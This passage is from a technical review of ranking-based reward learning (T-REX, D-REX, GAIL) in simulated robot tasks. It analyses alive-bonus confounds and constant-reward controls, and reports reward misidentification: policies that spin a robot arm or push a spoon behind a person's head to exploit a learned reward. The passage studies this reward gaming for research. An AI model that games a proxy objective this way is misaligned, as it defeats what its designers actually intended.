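D-REX's success in HalfCheetah suggests that a policy may be able to beat the demonstrator in these tasks even when its learned reward contains very little information. Control experiments can test this by training a policy on a reward that contains almost no information about the task, such as +1 for every step. If the policy still matches or beats the demonstrations, part of the gain comes from the test environment. These experiments cast doubt on whether much of the gain in Hopper comes from the learned reward, but they raise little doubt about the gain in HalfCheetah.

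### How a fall turns any positive reward into an alive bonus

A reinforcement learner adds up rewards until the episode ends and counts anything after that as zero. Suppose a hopper receives a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it does, and the discount factor is 0.99. Its discounted total is 6.6 if it falls after 10 steps, 44 if it falls after 100 and 69 if it never falls. The reward contains no information about hopping, but the learner gets more of it by staying upright. Staying upright also earns the benchmark's alive bonus, so the true return rises too. If the reward were −0.69 per step, the learner would do best by falling at once.

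Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that the rewards used in GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning) and related methods can be biased towards long or short episodes. GAIL trains a network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a state and action came from the demonstrator rather than the learner, and the learner earns more reward when D is higher. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it favours long episodes however badly the discriminator performs. Another, log D, is never positive, so it favours short ones.

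A bias towards long episodes helps in Hopper but hurts in tasks that should end quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues used 600 human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to reach for a block in as few steps as possible. With the non-negative reward, the arm failed completely because staying near the demonstrated states earned more reward than finishing. It succeeded once they let the discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing that reward at zero.

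*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolated the bias in two tasks with three states each. The learner can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two of the three GAIL implementations tested matched the expert on the +1 task but did worse than random on the −1 task, and the third succeeded only on the −1 task. Implementation choices can therefore bias GAIL toward long or short episodes.

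The documentation for imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, includes the warning "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". It notes that early termination also speeds up reinforcement learning, because the learner spends fewer steps in states it can't recover from. Someone has to design the termination rule for each task, so the rule gives a method some information about the goal even if the method never has access to the true reward.

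### GAIL beats the best hopper demonstration without a ranking

Brown and colleagues trained GAIL on all the demonstrations in each T-REX stage, without indicating which were better. The table compares the distance the resulting policy covered with that of the best demonstration.

| Task and stage | Best demonstration (m) | GAIL (m) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 7.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 8.42 |
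| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 26.28 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 8.09 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.99 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 12.63 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 5.84 |

GAIL went 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the best hopper demonstration, and at stage 2 it also went further than T-REX. Brown and colleagues' D-REX experiments show the same contrast between tasks. In Hopper, GAIL's return was 2,700.2 and D-REX's was 2,072.0, and GAIL's results varied less than half as much. In HalfCheetah, GAIL scored 85.2, less than half the demonstrator's 187.7.

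GAIL beat its best demonstration by a factor of two, which is unexpected for an imitation method. The most likely explanation is that it roughly copied the demonstrators' pace but fell later than they did. This is an inference, because neither paper gives the formula for GAIL's reward or reports how long the hoppers stayed up.

Measuring distance instead of return doesn't remove this effect. T-REX covered 15.13 metres in Hopper's stage 1. If the best demonstration hopped at about 1.9 metres per second and fell after about two seconds, it would have covered the same distance by staying up for the full eight-second episode, so T-REX's whole gain could have come from staying upright. If the demonstration lasted the full eight seconds, the gain came from speed. Brown and colleagues describe the demonstrations as 1,000 steps long, which suggests the gain came from speed, but a poorly trained hopper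 rarely stays up for that long, so some recordings may contain several short episodes.

Ant's episodes can also end early, but GAIL gained nothing there. The stage 1 ants hardly moved, so copying them for longer would add little distance. A four-legged body is probably also less likely than a single leg to end its episode early, so it has less to gain from surviving longer.

### What a constant reward achieves

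Kostrikov and colleagues tested the alive bonus in Hopper by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, which gives the constant reward of 0.69 in the example above. With no demonstrations and no reward learning, the policy reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. A hopper that stands still for a full episode also earns 1,000, so the policy may not have learned to hop.

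That score almost equals the average of 1,029.1 for D-REX's hopper demonstrations, but it is only about half of what D-REX earned. A constant reward can therefore explain how a policy might match the demonstrator, but not how it did better. The improvement might come from surviving longer while earning points at the demonstrator's rate. If the 1,000 recorded steps contained two or more complete episodes, those episodes averaged at most 500 steps, and the demonstrator earned an average of at least 2.06 points per step. A hopper that kept up this rate for 1,000 steps without falling would earn at least 2,058, almost exactly D-REX's score. In that case, D-REX might have learned only to avoid falling while otherwise moving as the demonstrator did.

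Brown and colleagues were aware of the problem. For the D-REX paper they trained a "live-long" baseline, a PPO policy that receives +1 for every time step, but they published its results only for Atari games. The table gives each policy's average score and the highest demonstration score.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Live-long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
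| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.85 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.75 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX beat the live-long policy, which is rewarded only for surviving, in every game except Pong, so it learned more than a survival bonus. However, the live-long policy also beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games. Its gain over the best demonstration was about three quarters of D-REX's in Q*bert, two thirds in Beam Rider and a quarter in Breakout. The live-long policy scored almost zero in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing.

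Running the same baseline in Hopper would have taken little extra work. It would have been more informative there than in most of the games, because Hopper's true reward includes an explicit alive bonus.

### Did the learned rewards contain an alive bonus?

Adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change T-REX's ranking loss. A T-REX reward in Hopper could therefore favour survival or an early fall, depending on the constant that training happened to produce. Dividing each network's output by its standard deviation doesn't fix this, because it changes the reward's size but not its sign. A constant that favours an early fall could help explain T-REX's shorter distance at stage 2.

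D-REX's snippets could be any length up to 50 steps. A hopper that acts mostly at random falls within a fraction of a second, so its recordings may have been too short to supply long snippets. If the recordings stopped at the fall, longer snippets would tend to come from cleaner runs, and a network could predict much of the ranking by giving every state the same positive reward. Before training the policy, Brown and colleagues normalised the reward with a running mean and standard deviation, which would have removed this constant reward if they subtracted the mean.

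In Atari games, Brown and colleagues found that D-REX often learned an alive bonus, a small positive reward for staying alive, and the policy sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. They fixed this by adding recordings of a player who does nothing and ranking them last. This ranking gives the learner useful information about the task that doesn't come from the demonstrator, namely that inactivity is bad.

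The control cost that T-REX added to its learned reward matters more in Ant than in Hopper. After normalisation, each network's reward had a standard deviation of about 1 across steps. In Hopper, the control cost is negligible by comparison, but in Ant, running every motor at half command incurs a control cost equal to one standard deviation of a network's reward.

Brown and colleagues checked that the control cost alone doesn't produce forward movement. This is a good control for HalfCheetah but a poor one for Hopper, because a reward that is never positive does not encourage staying upright. Adding a constant +1 to the control cost would have tested whether rewarding the body for staying upright is enough to produce forward movement.

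### Wrong rewards on recorded data

Several researchers have run constant-reward controls in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner must find a policy from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the simulator. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used D4RL, a public collection of such recordings. They replaced every reward in a data set with zero or with the data set's average reward, then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the actions that turned out better than expected.

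They also learned rewards from randomly chosen pairs of snippets, labelled by true return, as their T-REX baseline. The table scores all three rewards on their scale for learned rewards, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the same training method with the true reward. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data from the training that led up to it.

| Data set | Zero reward | Averaged reward | Learned reward |
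|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 95 | 97 | 102 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 89 | 72 | 111 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 103 | 106 | 104 |
| Hopper random | 10 | 106 | 82 |
| Hopper medium | 83 | 104 | 90 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 91 | 108 | 98 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 94 | 99 | 81 |
| Hopper expert | 74 | 108 | 69 |

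In Hopper, the averaged reward beat both the learned reward and the zero reward on all five data sets. It beat the zero reward most clearly on the random data. The alive bonus makes Hopper's average reward positive, so we would expect these results if a positive constant rewards survival and a zero reward doesn't. The learned reward distinguished better snippets from worse ones but may have lacked the right constant.

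In HalfCheetah, the learned reward beat both trivial rewards on four data sets and fell between them on the fifth. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the results are averages over only three random seeds. The choice of constant reward should matter little when no episode ends early, yet the results for the zero and averaged rewards differ by 17 points on the medium-expert data. The learned reward led by a large margin only on the random and medium-expert data, and the policies trained on random data hardly moved forward even with the true reward, earning a return of 11.

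Zero reward scores highly in HalfCheetah because advantage-weighted regression then reduces to behavioural cloning, so a policy trained on decent recordings copies them. The scores don't show that the body runs well without a reward. T-REX and D-REX, by contrast, train their final policies from scratch in the simulator, where a zero reward would give the learner nothing to optimise.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test and trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. Besides zero reward, they tried random rewards between 0 and 1 and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper data sets, policies trained on these wrong rewards performed well, and some beat policies trained on the true reward. Reversing the sign should reward a hopper for moving backwards and falling early, so the algorithms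 can't have succeeded by maximising the reward they received.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to pessimism. Offline algorithms assign low values to situations that the recordings don't cover, because they can't test what would happen there. A recording that stops at a fall contains nothing after it, so the algorithm avoids falling to stay within the situations the recordings cover. In Hopper's medium data set, return was almost proportional to episode length, so avoiding a fall was nearly the same as earning a high return. In HalfCheetah, where all episodes have equal length, policies trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than the recorded behaviour or a clone of it.

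PPO isn't pessimistic in this sense, so the survival instinct can't directly explain T-REX's or D-REX's results. The relationship between return and episode length might still matter, though. If return rises almost in proportion to survival time, a ranking by return is nearly a ranking by survival time and contains little separate information about speed. This may have been true of T-REX's hopper demonstrations.

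Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much a data set helps a learner that lacks the true reward. They train policies on zero, random and reversed rewards and take the lowest true return of the three. They then divide the best achievable return by the difference between it and that lowest return. If the best achievable return is 3,000 and the worst policy earns 2,700, the measure is 3,000/300 = 10. If the worst policy earns only 300, the measure is about 1.1. A similar test for ranking-based methods would train policies in the simulator on a constant reward, a random reward and the reversed learned reward, and report their scores beside the score from the original learned reward.

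### What the controls leave standing in each task

In Hopper, GAIL's results and the constant-reward experiments undermine most claims based on beating the best demonstration. T-REX still went 7 metres further than GAIL at stage 1 and 3 metres further at stage 3, though it went slightly less far at stage 2. Chen and colleagues' reruns, in which a fall did not end the episode, provide better evidence. In these reruns, D-REX earned 1,574 points, against 1,253 for the best demonstration. If the alive bonus continued after a fall, as in older versions of the task, every policy received 1,000 points from it. The remaining points would then correspond to 4.6 metres of forward progress for D-REX and 2 metres for the demonstration. Some of the gain in Hopper therefore seems real, although the reruns used a different demonstrator and a different reinforcement learner from the original.

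T-REX's only gain in Ant, at stage 1, was already too small to count for much. The reruns by Chen and colleagues are again more convincing, because D-REX's ant must have walked a fair distance in them, and a constant reward doesn't favor walking over standing still.

HalfCheetah's gains hold up under all of these controls. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a constant reward gives every policy the same total and can't favor running over lying still. GAIL used the same simulated body and fell well short of the best demonstration at every stage, so not every imitation method makes this body run well. The rankings must have supplied useful information.

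The rankings may not have needed to contain much information, since x-velocity alone captures nearly the whole objective. A reward could favor higher or lower values of any one of the 17 inputs, which gives 34 options, and choosing among them takes about five yes-or-no answers. A useful control would compare T-REX with a reward that uses only the input most correlated with rank. If the two performed equally well, the HalfCheetah results would not show that the network had learned anything more complex.

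The test environment can also help by leaving only one sensible goal. A half-cheetah can run forwards, run backwards, tumble or stay where it is, and only running forwards looks like an accomplishment. A crude reward that happens to favour running forwards will therefore seem to capture the demonstrator's goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a similar problem in tasks where the agent should finish quickly. In simple tasks of this kind, an agent given a constant negative reward completed the task without any demonstrations.

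One remedy is to give the same body several goals, so that no constant reward could produce all the behaviours. Shin and colleagues did this with CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it. The usual version ends when the pole falls, so any positive constant reward would teach a learner to balance it. They removed that rule, recorded 1,000 random runs of 200 steps, and used comparisons between snippets to teach three behaviours: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise.

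The learned policies balanced the pole for an average of 111 steps, up from 23 in the random recordings. They spun it clockwise for 128 steps, up from 71, and anticlockwise for 190, up from 72. Balancing works best with the pole upright and the cart near the middle of the track. Comparisons were enough to teach this, but the random recordings included poles leaning both ways and carts on both sides of the middle, so the optimum was within the range of the data.

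## Experiments that change the objective: HalfCheetah against reaching, feeding and scratching

Tien and colleagues tested learning rewards from comparisons on harder goals than balancing a pole, including robot arms that reach for a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. The learned rewards ordered held-out pairs of runs accurately, but the policies trained on them mostly failed. HalfCheetah was a partial exception, since its policy earned 86% of the ceiling with one of three data sets.

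### From an expert policy to 52,326 ranked pairs

For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then added noise to it at levels of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 to produce runs that ranged from expert performance to flailing. They ranked every pair of runs by true return rather than by noise level, so the labels had no mistakes. Forty runs gave 780 pairs, 120 runs gave 7,140 and 324 runs gave 52,326. Another 60 runs gave 1,770 pairs for testing.

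A network with two hidden layers learned a reward from the states and actions in these runs. Tien and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps, and scored it on the true reward, averaging over three random seeds. To make the test favorable to reward learning, they added inputs to the standard observations so that the network had everything it needed to compute the true reward.

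A bad policy can result from a bad reward or from a reinforcement learner that fails to optimise a good one. The experiments distinguished the two by scoring both the new policy and the expert with the learned reward. If the new policy is worse than the expert by the true reward but scores higher on the learned one, the reinforcement learner optimised the learned reward successfully, and that reward is wrong.

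Reacher is a MuJoCo task in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. Its reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, minus the sum of the squared motor commands. Feeding and scratching come from Assistive Gym, a simulator of robots that care for people. The feeding reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, where the food ends up, motor effort and how hard the robot presses against the person. The scratching reward requires the tool to touch the itch, keep moving between contact points and press no harder than a set limit. In a fourth task, Lunar Lander, a spacecraft earns reward for getting closer to the landing pad, slowing down and staying upright.

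All four rewards have an optimum inside the range of possible behaviour. A fingertip can miss the target on any side, and a lander can drift left or right of the pad. HalfCheetah's reward has no such optimum, because running faster almost always earns more.

### High test accuracy and poor policies

The table gives the results with 52,326 ranked pairs. Success is the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task. Lunar Lander has no predefined measure of success.

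| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 | −47.2 | 248.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | – | – | −747.1 | 178.6 |

In every row, the learned reward was higher for the policy trained on it than for the expert. In Reacher, the policy scored 45.0 and the expert 3.4, even though the expert succeeded eight times as often. These are clear cases of reward misidentification, and a user who checked only accuracy on held-out pairs would have missed them.

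The effect of more data varied by task. Success in feeding rose from 0.057 with 780 pairs to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326, so still more data might have solved the task. Success in scratching barely rose, from 0 to 0.003 to 0.013. In Reacher, the largest data set produced the most accurate reward but the worst true return, at −42.7 compared with −13.3 for the smallest set.

### The spoon behind the head and the spinning arm

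Feeding failed because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs, so they gave little evidence about positions behind it. Suppose we measure the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, with −20 cm in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and +10 cm behind it. The true reward depends on the absolute distance to the mouth (20, 0 and 10 cm at these positions), so it peaks at the mouth. A reward equal to the signed position also ranks the mouth above the point 20 cm in front, but it keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the head.

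Because hardly any runs went past the mouth, the two rewards rank almost every pair of runs the same way. The network learned something close to the signed version, and the policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Tien and colleagues examined how the learned reward changed with the spoon's position and found an almost constant slope. A correct reward's slope would change sign when the spoon passed the mouth.

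This is the target-speed problem again, except that the expert runs included the optimum, since the expert did deliver food to the mouth. The data had too few examples of behaviour past the optimum for the network to learn that the reward falls again there. A ranking can therefore mislead the learner even when it includes the best behaviour.

Reward learning failed on Reacher because the network gave a small positive weight to angular velocity, which does not affect the true reward. It learned this weight because states with high reward in the training data had slightly higher angular velocities on average. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below one that reached the target, but it ranked a folded, spinning arm above both, so the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast.

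A small weight is harmless only while the input stays small. Suppose a network gives 1 point for touching the target and 0.01 points per unit of angular velocity. At a velocity of 5, spinning adds only 0.05 points, so reaching is clearly better. At a velocity of 200, spinning adds 2 points, twice as much as touching the target. If the recorded runs never exceed a velocity of 5, the held-out pairs won't either, so the test accuracy stays high even though the policy can spin faster than that.

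In scratching, the network gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints. The robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while trying to keep the tool near the itch. As in feeding, the learned reward also followed a signed distance where the absolute distance mattered.

### HalfCheetah with the same procedure

The results for HalfCheetah follow a different pattern. The expert's true return was 3,446.6, with a success rate of 0.860.

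| Ranked pairs | Validation accuracy | True return | Success | Learned score of new policy | Learned score of expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,626.5 | 0.397 | 1,608 | 1,101 |
| 7,140 | 99.3% | 2,968.3 | 0.647 | 684 | 676 |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 1,236.7 | 0.330 | 191 | 816 |

Only the smallest data set produced a clearly misidentified reward. That reward scored the new policy well above the expert, although the policy's true return was less than half of the expert's. With 7,140 pairs, the learned reward scored the new policy and the expert almost equally, and the policy's true return was not far below the expert's. The largest data set produced the worst policy, but its learned reward scored the expert more than four times as high as that policy. Tien and colleagues therefore attribute this result to failed policy training rather than to the reward. They explain the better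 rewards by the task's simplicity, since its true reward "essentially only depends on one feature", the x-velocity, which the network observes directly.

The attribution is only partly convincing. The reinforcement learner did fail to collect most of the available learned reward, since an expert-like policy would have earned over 600 points more. But scoring the expert above one poor policy doesn't prove that the reward's optimum is good. A longer search might have found the expert's gait, or some strange movement that scored even higher. Tien and colleagues expect that better tuning and longer training would produce a good policy, which is plausible given the 7,140-pair result, but they don't report such a run.

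Reacher's much worse result is more likely due to its objective than to the size of the problem. In HalfCheetah, the network needs to learn that one input should be as large as possible, while in Reacher it needs to combine the components of a distance so that an error in any direction lowers the reward. Size can't explain the result because Reacher is the smaller problem. It has two motors, and its reward network takes 13 inputs, including the motor commands, whereas HalfCheetah has six motors and 17 observed quantities before any commands.

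Success is also judged differently than in the T-REX experiments. With the poorest demonstrations, T-REX's half-cheetah covered only 24% of the ceiling distance, but this counted as a success because the best demonstration was much slower. The policy learned from 780 pairs is considered a failure, although it earned 47% of the expert's return. A reward that is misidentified by the standard of Tien and colleagues can still produce a policy that beats weak demonstrations.

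### What makes a reward hard to read from the inputs

Tien and colleagues then varied the learning conditions one at a time. These tests are more informative than comparing tasks, because the robot and the true reward stay the same while the learner's inputs or labels change.

They first tested the effect of distractors, inputs that don't affect the true reward. Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs are distractors: the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates. Removing all eight greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number put back. Removing distractors didn't help in feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does use. Keeping only the relevant inputs therefore doesn't solve the problem if the network has learned the wrong function of them.

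HalfCheetah also has many inputs that play little or no part in its reward. They may do less harm because x-velocity alone predicts rank so well that the other inputs have little left to explain. Movements that correlate with speed, such as faster strides, also tend to move the cheetah forward, whereas moving the joints faster in Reacher doesn't bring the fingertip closer to the target.

Imperfect labels made the results worse. The simulated rankers each had a different fault: one made more mistakes when two returns were close, one gave less weight to the early part of each run, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one got a random tenth of the labels wrong. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. In one series of tests, the ranker that made more mistakes on close returns mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, but adding more of its data still lowered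 performance.

T-REX's Hopper policy, by contrast, tolerated about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the kinds of error and the measures of success differ. Still, a few wrong labels should matter less when one obvious quantity explains nearly all the other labels. The learner also couldn't use the mistakes to estimate how far apart two returns were, because it saw each pair only once. Skalse and colleagues show that such estimates are possible with unlimited data.

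In the clearest test of an objective that is harder to infer, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward network. With everything visible, the policy succeeded in 97.3% of episodes, far above the 60.3% in the main feeding experiment, so results evidently vary a good deal with the set-up. With the food hidden, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward, without observing the food, succeeded in 99% of episodes. This shows that the robot could feed a person without seeing the food, so the low success rate came from the reward network's failure to learn the objective.

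Unlike the other problems, hidden causes also produced a detectable error on the kind of behaviour used for reward learning. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they are equivalent. On that behaviour, the distance was 0.684 with the food hidden and 0.165 with it visible. With noisy labels, it was slightly smaller than with clean labels (0.136 against 0.165), and the error became apparent only on the behaviour of trained policies. Computing EPIC requires the true reward, however, so an ordinary user couldn't run this check.

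Scratching shows that giving the network every relevant quantity may not be enough either. It already had the positions, forces and previous contact point that define a scratch, yet the robot did not learn to scratch with more data, larger networks, fewer distractors or perfect labels. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added one input, "scratched", which indicated whether the robot had just completed a scratching motion.

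A scratch requires several conditions to hold at once. Force helps only when the tool is on the itch, and a movement counts only if it starts and ends in contact. But the learned reward changed with each input at a fairly constant rate, regardless of the others. Rewarding forward speed requires no such combination, and HalfCheetah's observations already contain the equivalent of the "scratched" input.

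### Limits of the comparison

These experiments don't test whether a policy can beat its demonstrator. The data included runs by an expert trained on the true reward, so a policy that matched the best runs would already have reached the performance ceiling. The feeding policy would pass a T-REX-style test against a weak enough demonstrator, because a policy that succeeds 60% of the time outperforms one that succeeds 30% of the time. In scratching, where the policy succeeded 1.3% of the time, almost any demonstrator with some skill would outperform it.

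The expert runs should have made the learner's task easier, because with only suboptimal runs the network would have to infer what a successful scratch looks like without having seen one. The failures are therefore evidence against ranking-based learning on these objectives, although they don't show how much a policy could improve on mediocre demonstrations. Noise injection doesn't seem to have caused them, because runs from successive training checkpoints, which T-REX used, gave similar or worse results in Reacher.

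The comparison with HalfCheetah also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the tasks differ in body, simulator, number of inputs and reinforcement learning algorithm as well. A cleaner experiment would change only HalfCheetah's objective.

### New goals for the same bodies

Two years before T-REX, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained familiar simulated robots on new goals in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons between short video clips, and taught HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg using 800. Each took less than an hour of human time. A fall did not end the episode in their version of the backflip task, so learning to survive longer can't explain the backflips.

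Both goals differ from plain running, but the method also differs from T-REX. The learner had no demonstrations and began with random movements. As it improved, the researchers kept comparing clips of its latest attempts, so they could correct the reward whenever the policy exploited it. The new behaviours have no numerical score, and the evidence for them is video.

The backflip task also stays close to "more is better". Its goal replaces forward speed with rotation, but there is still no point beyond which more is worse. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later compared methods using a hand-written backflip reward from Christiano and colleagues, which it describes as rising with the number of flips in a given time. The people making the comparisons were likewise told to favour as many flips as possible in eight seconds. *Efficient Preference-Based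 Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) used the same hand-written reward to label comparisons automatically and without mistakes.

Asking for two flips in each jump makes the goal harder to observe. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Hopper learned double backflips from 300 human comparisons, using a reward model that considers earlier movements. A policy trained on a reward that depends only on the current state failed to learn them, probably because a hopper halfway through its first rotation can have the same posture and velocities as one halfway through its second. T-REX's locomotion rewards also depend only on the current state, so they should have the same limitation.

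Comparisons from earlier tasks might supply information that a ranking of slow runs lacks. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward network on comparisons from ten simulated manipulation tasks, then adapted it to six new ones using comparisons collected while the policy learned. The policies succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the new tasks, while an earlier method was given up to twenty times as many comparisons. If the earlier tasks instead had HalfCheetah run at various target speeds, they might teach the network that reward peaks at some speed and falls on both sides.

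*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) changed Ant's goal to walking without using one leg. An agent trained for ordinary walking scored 1,700 on the new goal, and an agent trained for that goal scored 3,900. The ranked data included runs by the 3,900-point agent, so the learner could do well without outperforming its best examples.

Work on trade-offs has moved faster. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that optimising a reward with several components yields the optimal policy if the reward matches the teacher's preferences perfectly. Such a reward is hard to learn from limited comparisons. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) attempted this with versions of Hopper and HalfCheetah with competing objectives. Simulated teachers with conflicting priorities compared clips, and the method learned a separate reward for each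 teacher.

With ordinary rankings, if a teacher always weights speed at 0.7 and jump height at 0.3, the comparisons constrain only that weighted sum, not how speed and height each contribute to it. Adikari and colleagues therefore varied the weights slightly between comparisons and gave the network the weights used in each one. They then trained a set of policies that make different compromises between the teachers. Of the methods they compared, theirs came closest on both objectives to policies trained on the true rewards.

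This is encouraging evidence on competing objectives, especially because the clips came from an early exploration phase, before the agent had practised either objective. The final policies were therefore probably better than most of the behaviour the teachers compared. But quantities such as speed, height and energy use can each be monotone even when they conflict. The network also received the number of components and their weights in each comparison, whereas T-REX receives only one ranking.

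Shin and colleagues provide further evidence that reward learning can handle a turning point when the data surround it. They also used mazes in which a ball has to reach a fixed place and the true reward falls with distance from it. The data showed the ball travelling between random points. With no more than 15 randomly chosen comparisons, the policies scored 78 and 72 in two mazes, on a scale where the same training method scores 100 with the true reward and at most 13 with a constant reward. The goal was easy to identify because the ball's coordinates were among only four inputs. The offline algorithm also kept the policy close to recorded behaviour, where the learned reward is most reliable.

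They also trained the ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit. The algorithm joined pieces of different recordings, which goes beyond copying any one of them, but each piece was already in the data.

None of these experiments tests whether a policy trained on a fixed set of suboptimal demonstrations, ranked for a changed goal, beats the best of them. Shin and colleagues come closest with their cart-pole experiment, but they compared the learned policies with the average random recording rather than the best one. With few resources, an experimenter could rank half-cheetah runs slower than a target speed, train T-REX on them and measure whether the policy stops accelerating at the target. Repeating this with a few runs above the target would show how much overshooting the data must include for the policy to stop there.

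### Remedies for reward confusion

Giving the reward network better inputs worked best in the experiments by Tien and colleagues. Removing distractors recovered much of the performance on Reacher, and adding a "scratched" input recovered performance on the scratching task. Both changes require someone to know which quantities matter, and a person who can define a successful scratch has already specified much of the reward by hand. For an objective such as joint wear, the owner would need to add a sensor or an estimate of load.

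Larger networks did not help reliably. In one comparison, a larger network came closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the ranked data used for training, with an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233. But it was further from the true reward on the behaviour of the trained policies, at 0.707 against 0.598.

Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data. They trained a second network to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's behaviour, used it to estimate how far the policy had strayed, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the learned reward. The penalty made performance worse at the strengths they tried. The second network stayed fixed while the policy trained, and the policy apparently found ways to exploit it as well. A penalty that worked would still be a problem for a method such as T-REX, because a half-cheetah can't run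 four times as fast as its best demonstration while staying close to the demonstrations.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to choose more informative comparisons from a fixed collection of runs. They built six small grid worlds with deliberate false cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so the learned reward can depend on calm water instead of the goal, which trains the agent to stop anywhere.

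The IMPEC method keeps a single ranked list of runs. A reward network that estimates its own uncertainty selects the run whose place in the list would be most informative, and a ranker compares that run with others until its place is clear. The method then adds all the comparisons that the new position implies. In a grid with lava to avoid, IMPEC's average return was 17.65, against 8.70 for ordinary preference learning with the same number of comparisons. The gains were small in the two tasks where the agent had to fetch a key (11.52 against 10.60) or go to a particular door (1.67 against 1.58).

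The statistical evidence is weak. With five seeds per task, only one of the six improvements had a p-value below 0.05, and three others had p-values between 0.08 and 0.10. In a separate test with 25 seeds, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.082). The ordinary method needed about ten times as many labelled pairs to become equally consistent. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti also warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to wrong labels, since one misplaced run affects every comparison derived from its position.

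IMPEC would probably add little to T-REX, which already has a complete ranking and uses all the comparisons that ranking implies. Choosing informative runs helps only if the collection contains some, and the grid-world data included expert runs.

Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own behaviour during training can work where a fixed collection fails. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks, using 700 human comparisons for each. One of these tasks was Reacher, where a later attempt with 52,326 fixed comparisons failed. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the results were poor. The reward network captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour.

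However, Tien and colleagues tried a similar remedy without success. Starting with a reward learned from recorded runs, they repeatedly collected ten runs from the latest policy, ranked them against one another and the earlier runs, and retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. The results may differ because Tien and colleagues compared whole runs, whereas Christiano and colleagues compared 1.5-second clips, which show more precisely which movements are good. Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty on motor commands from their tasks, which made Reacher's objective simpler.

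Even where it works, this remedy changes the problem, because the learner no longer has to extrapolate from the original ranking. Someone has to judge the policy's attempts as they improve, including attempts better than any demonstration.

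## Evidence from video games, human judges and robots

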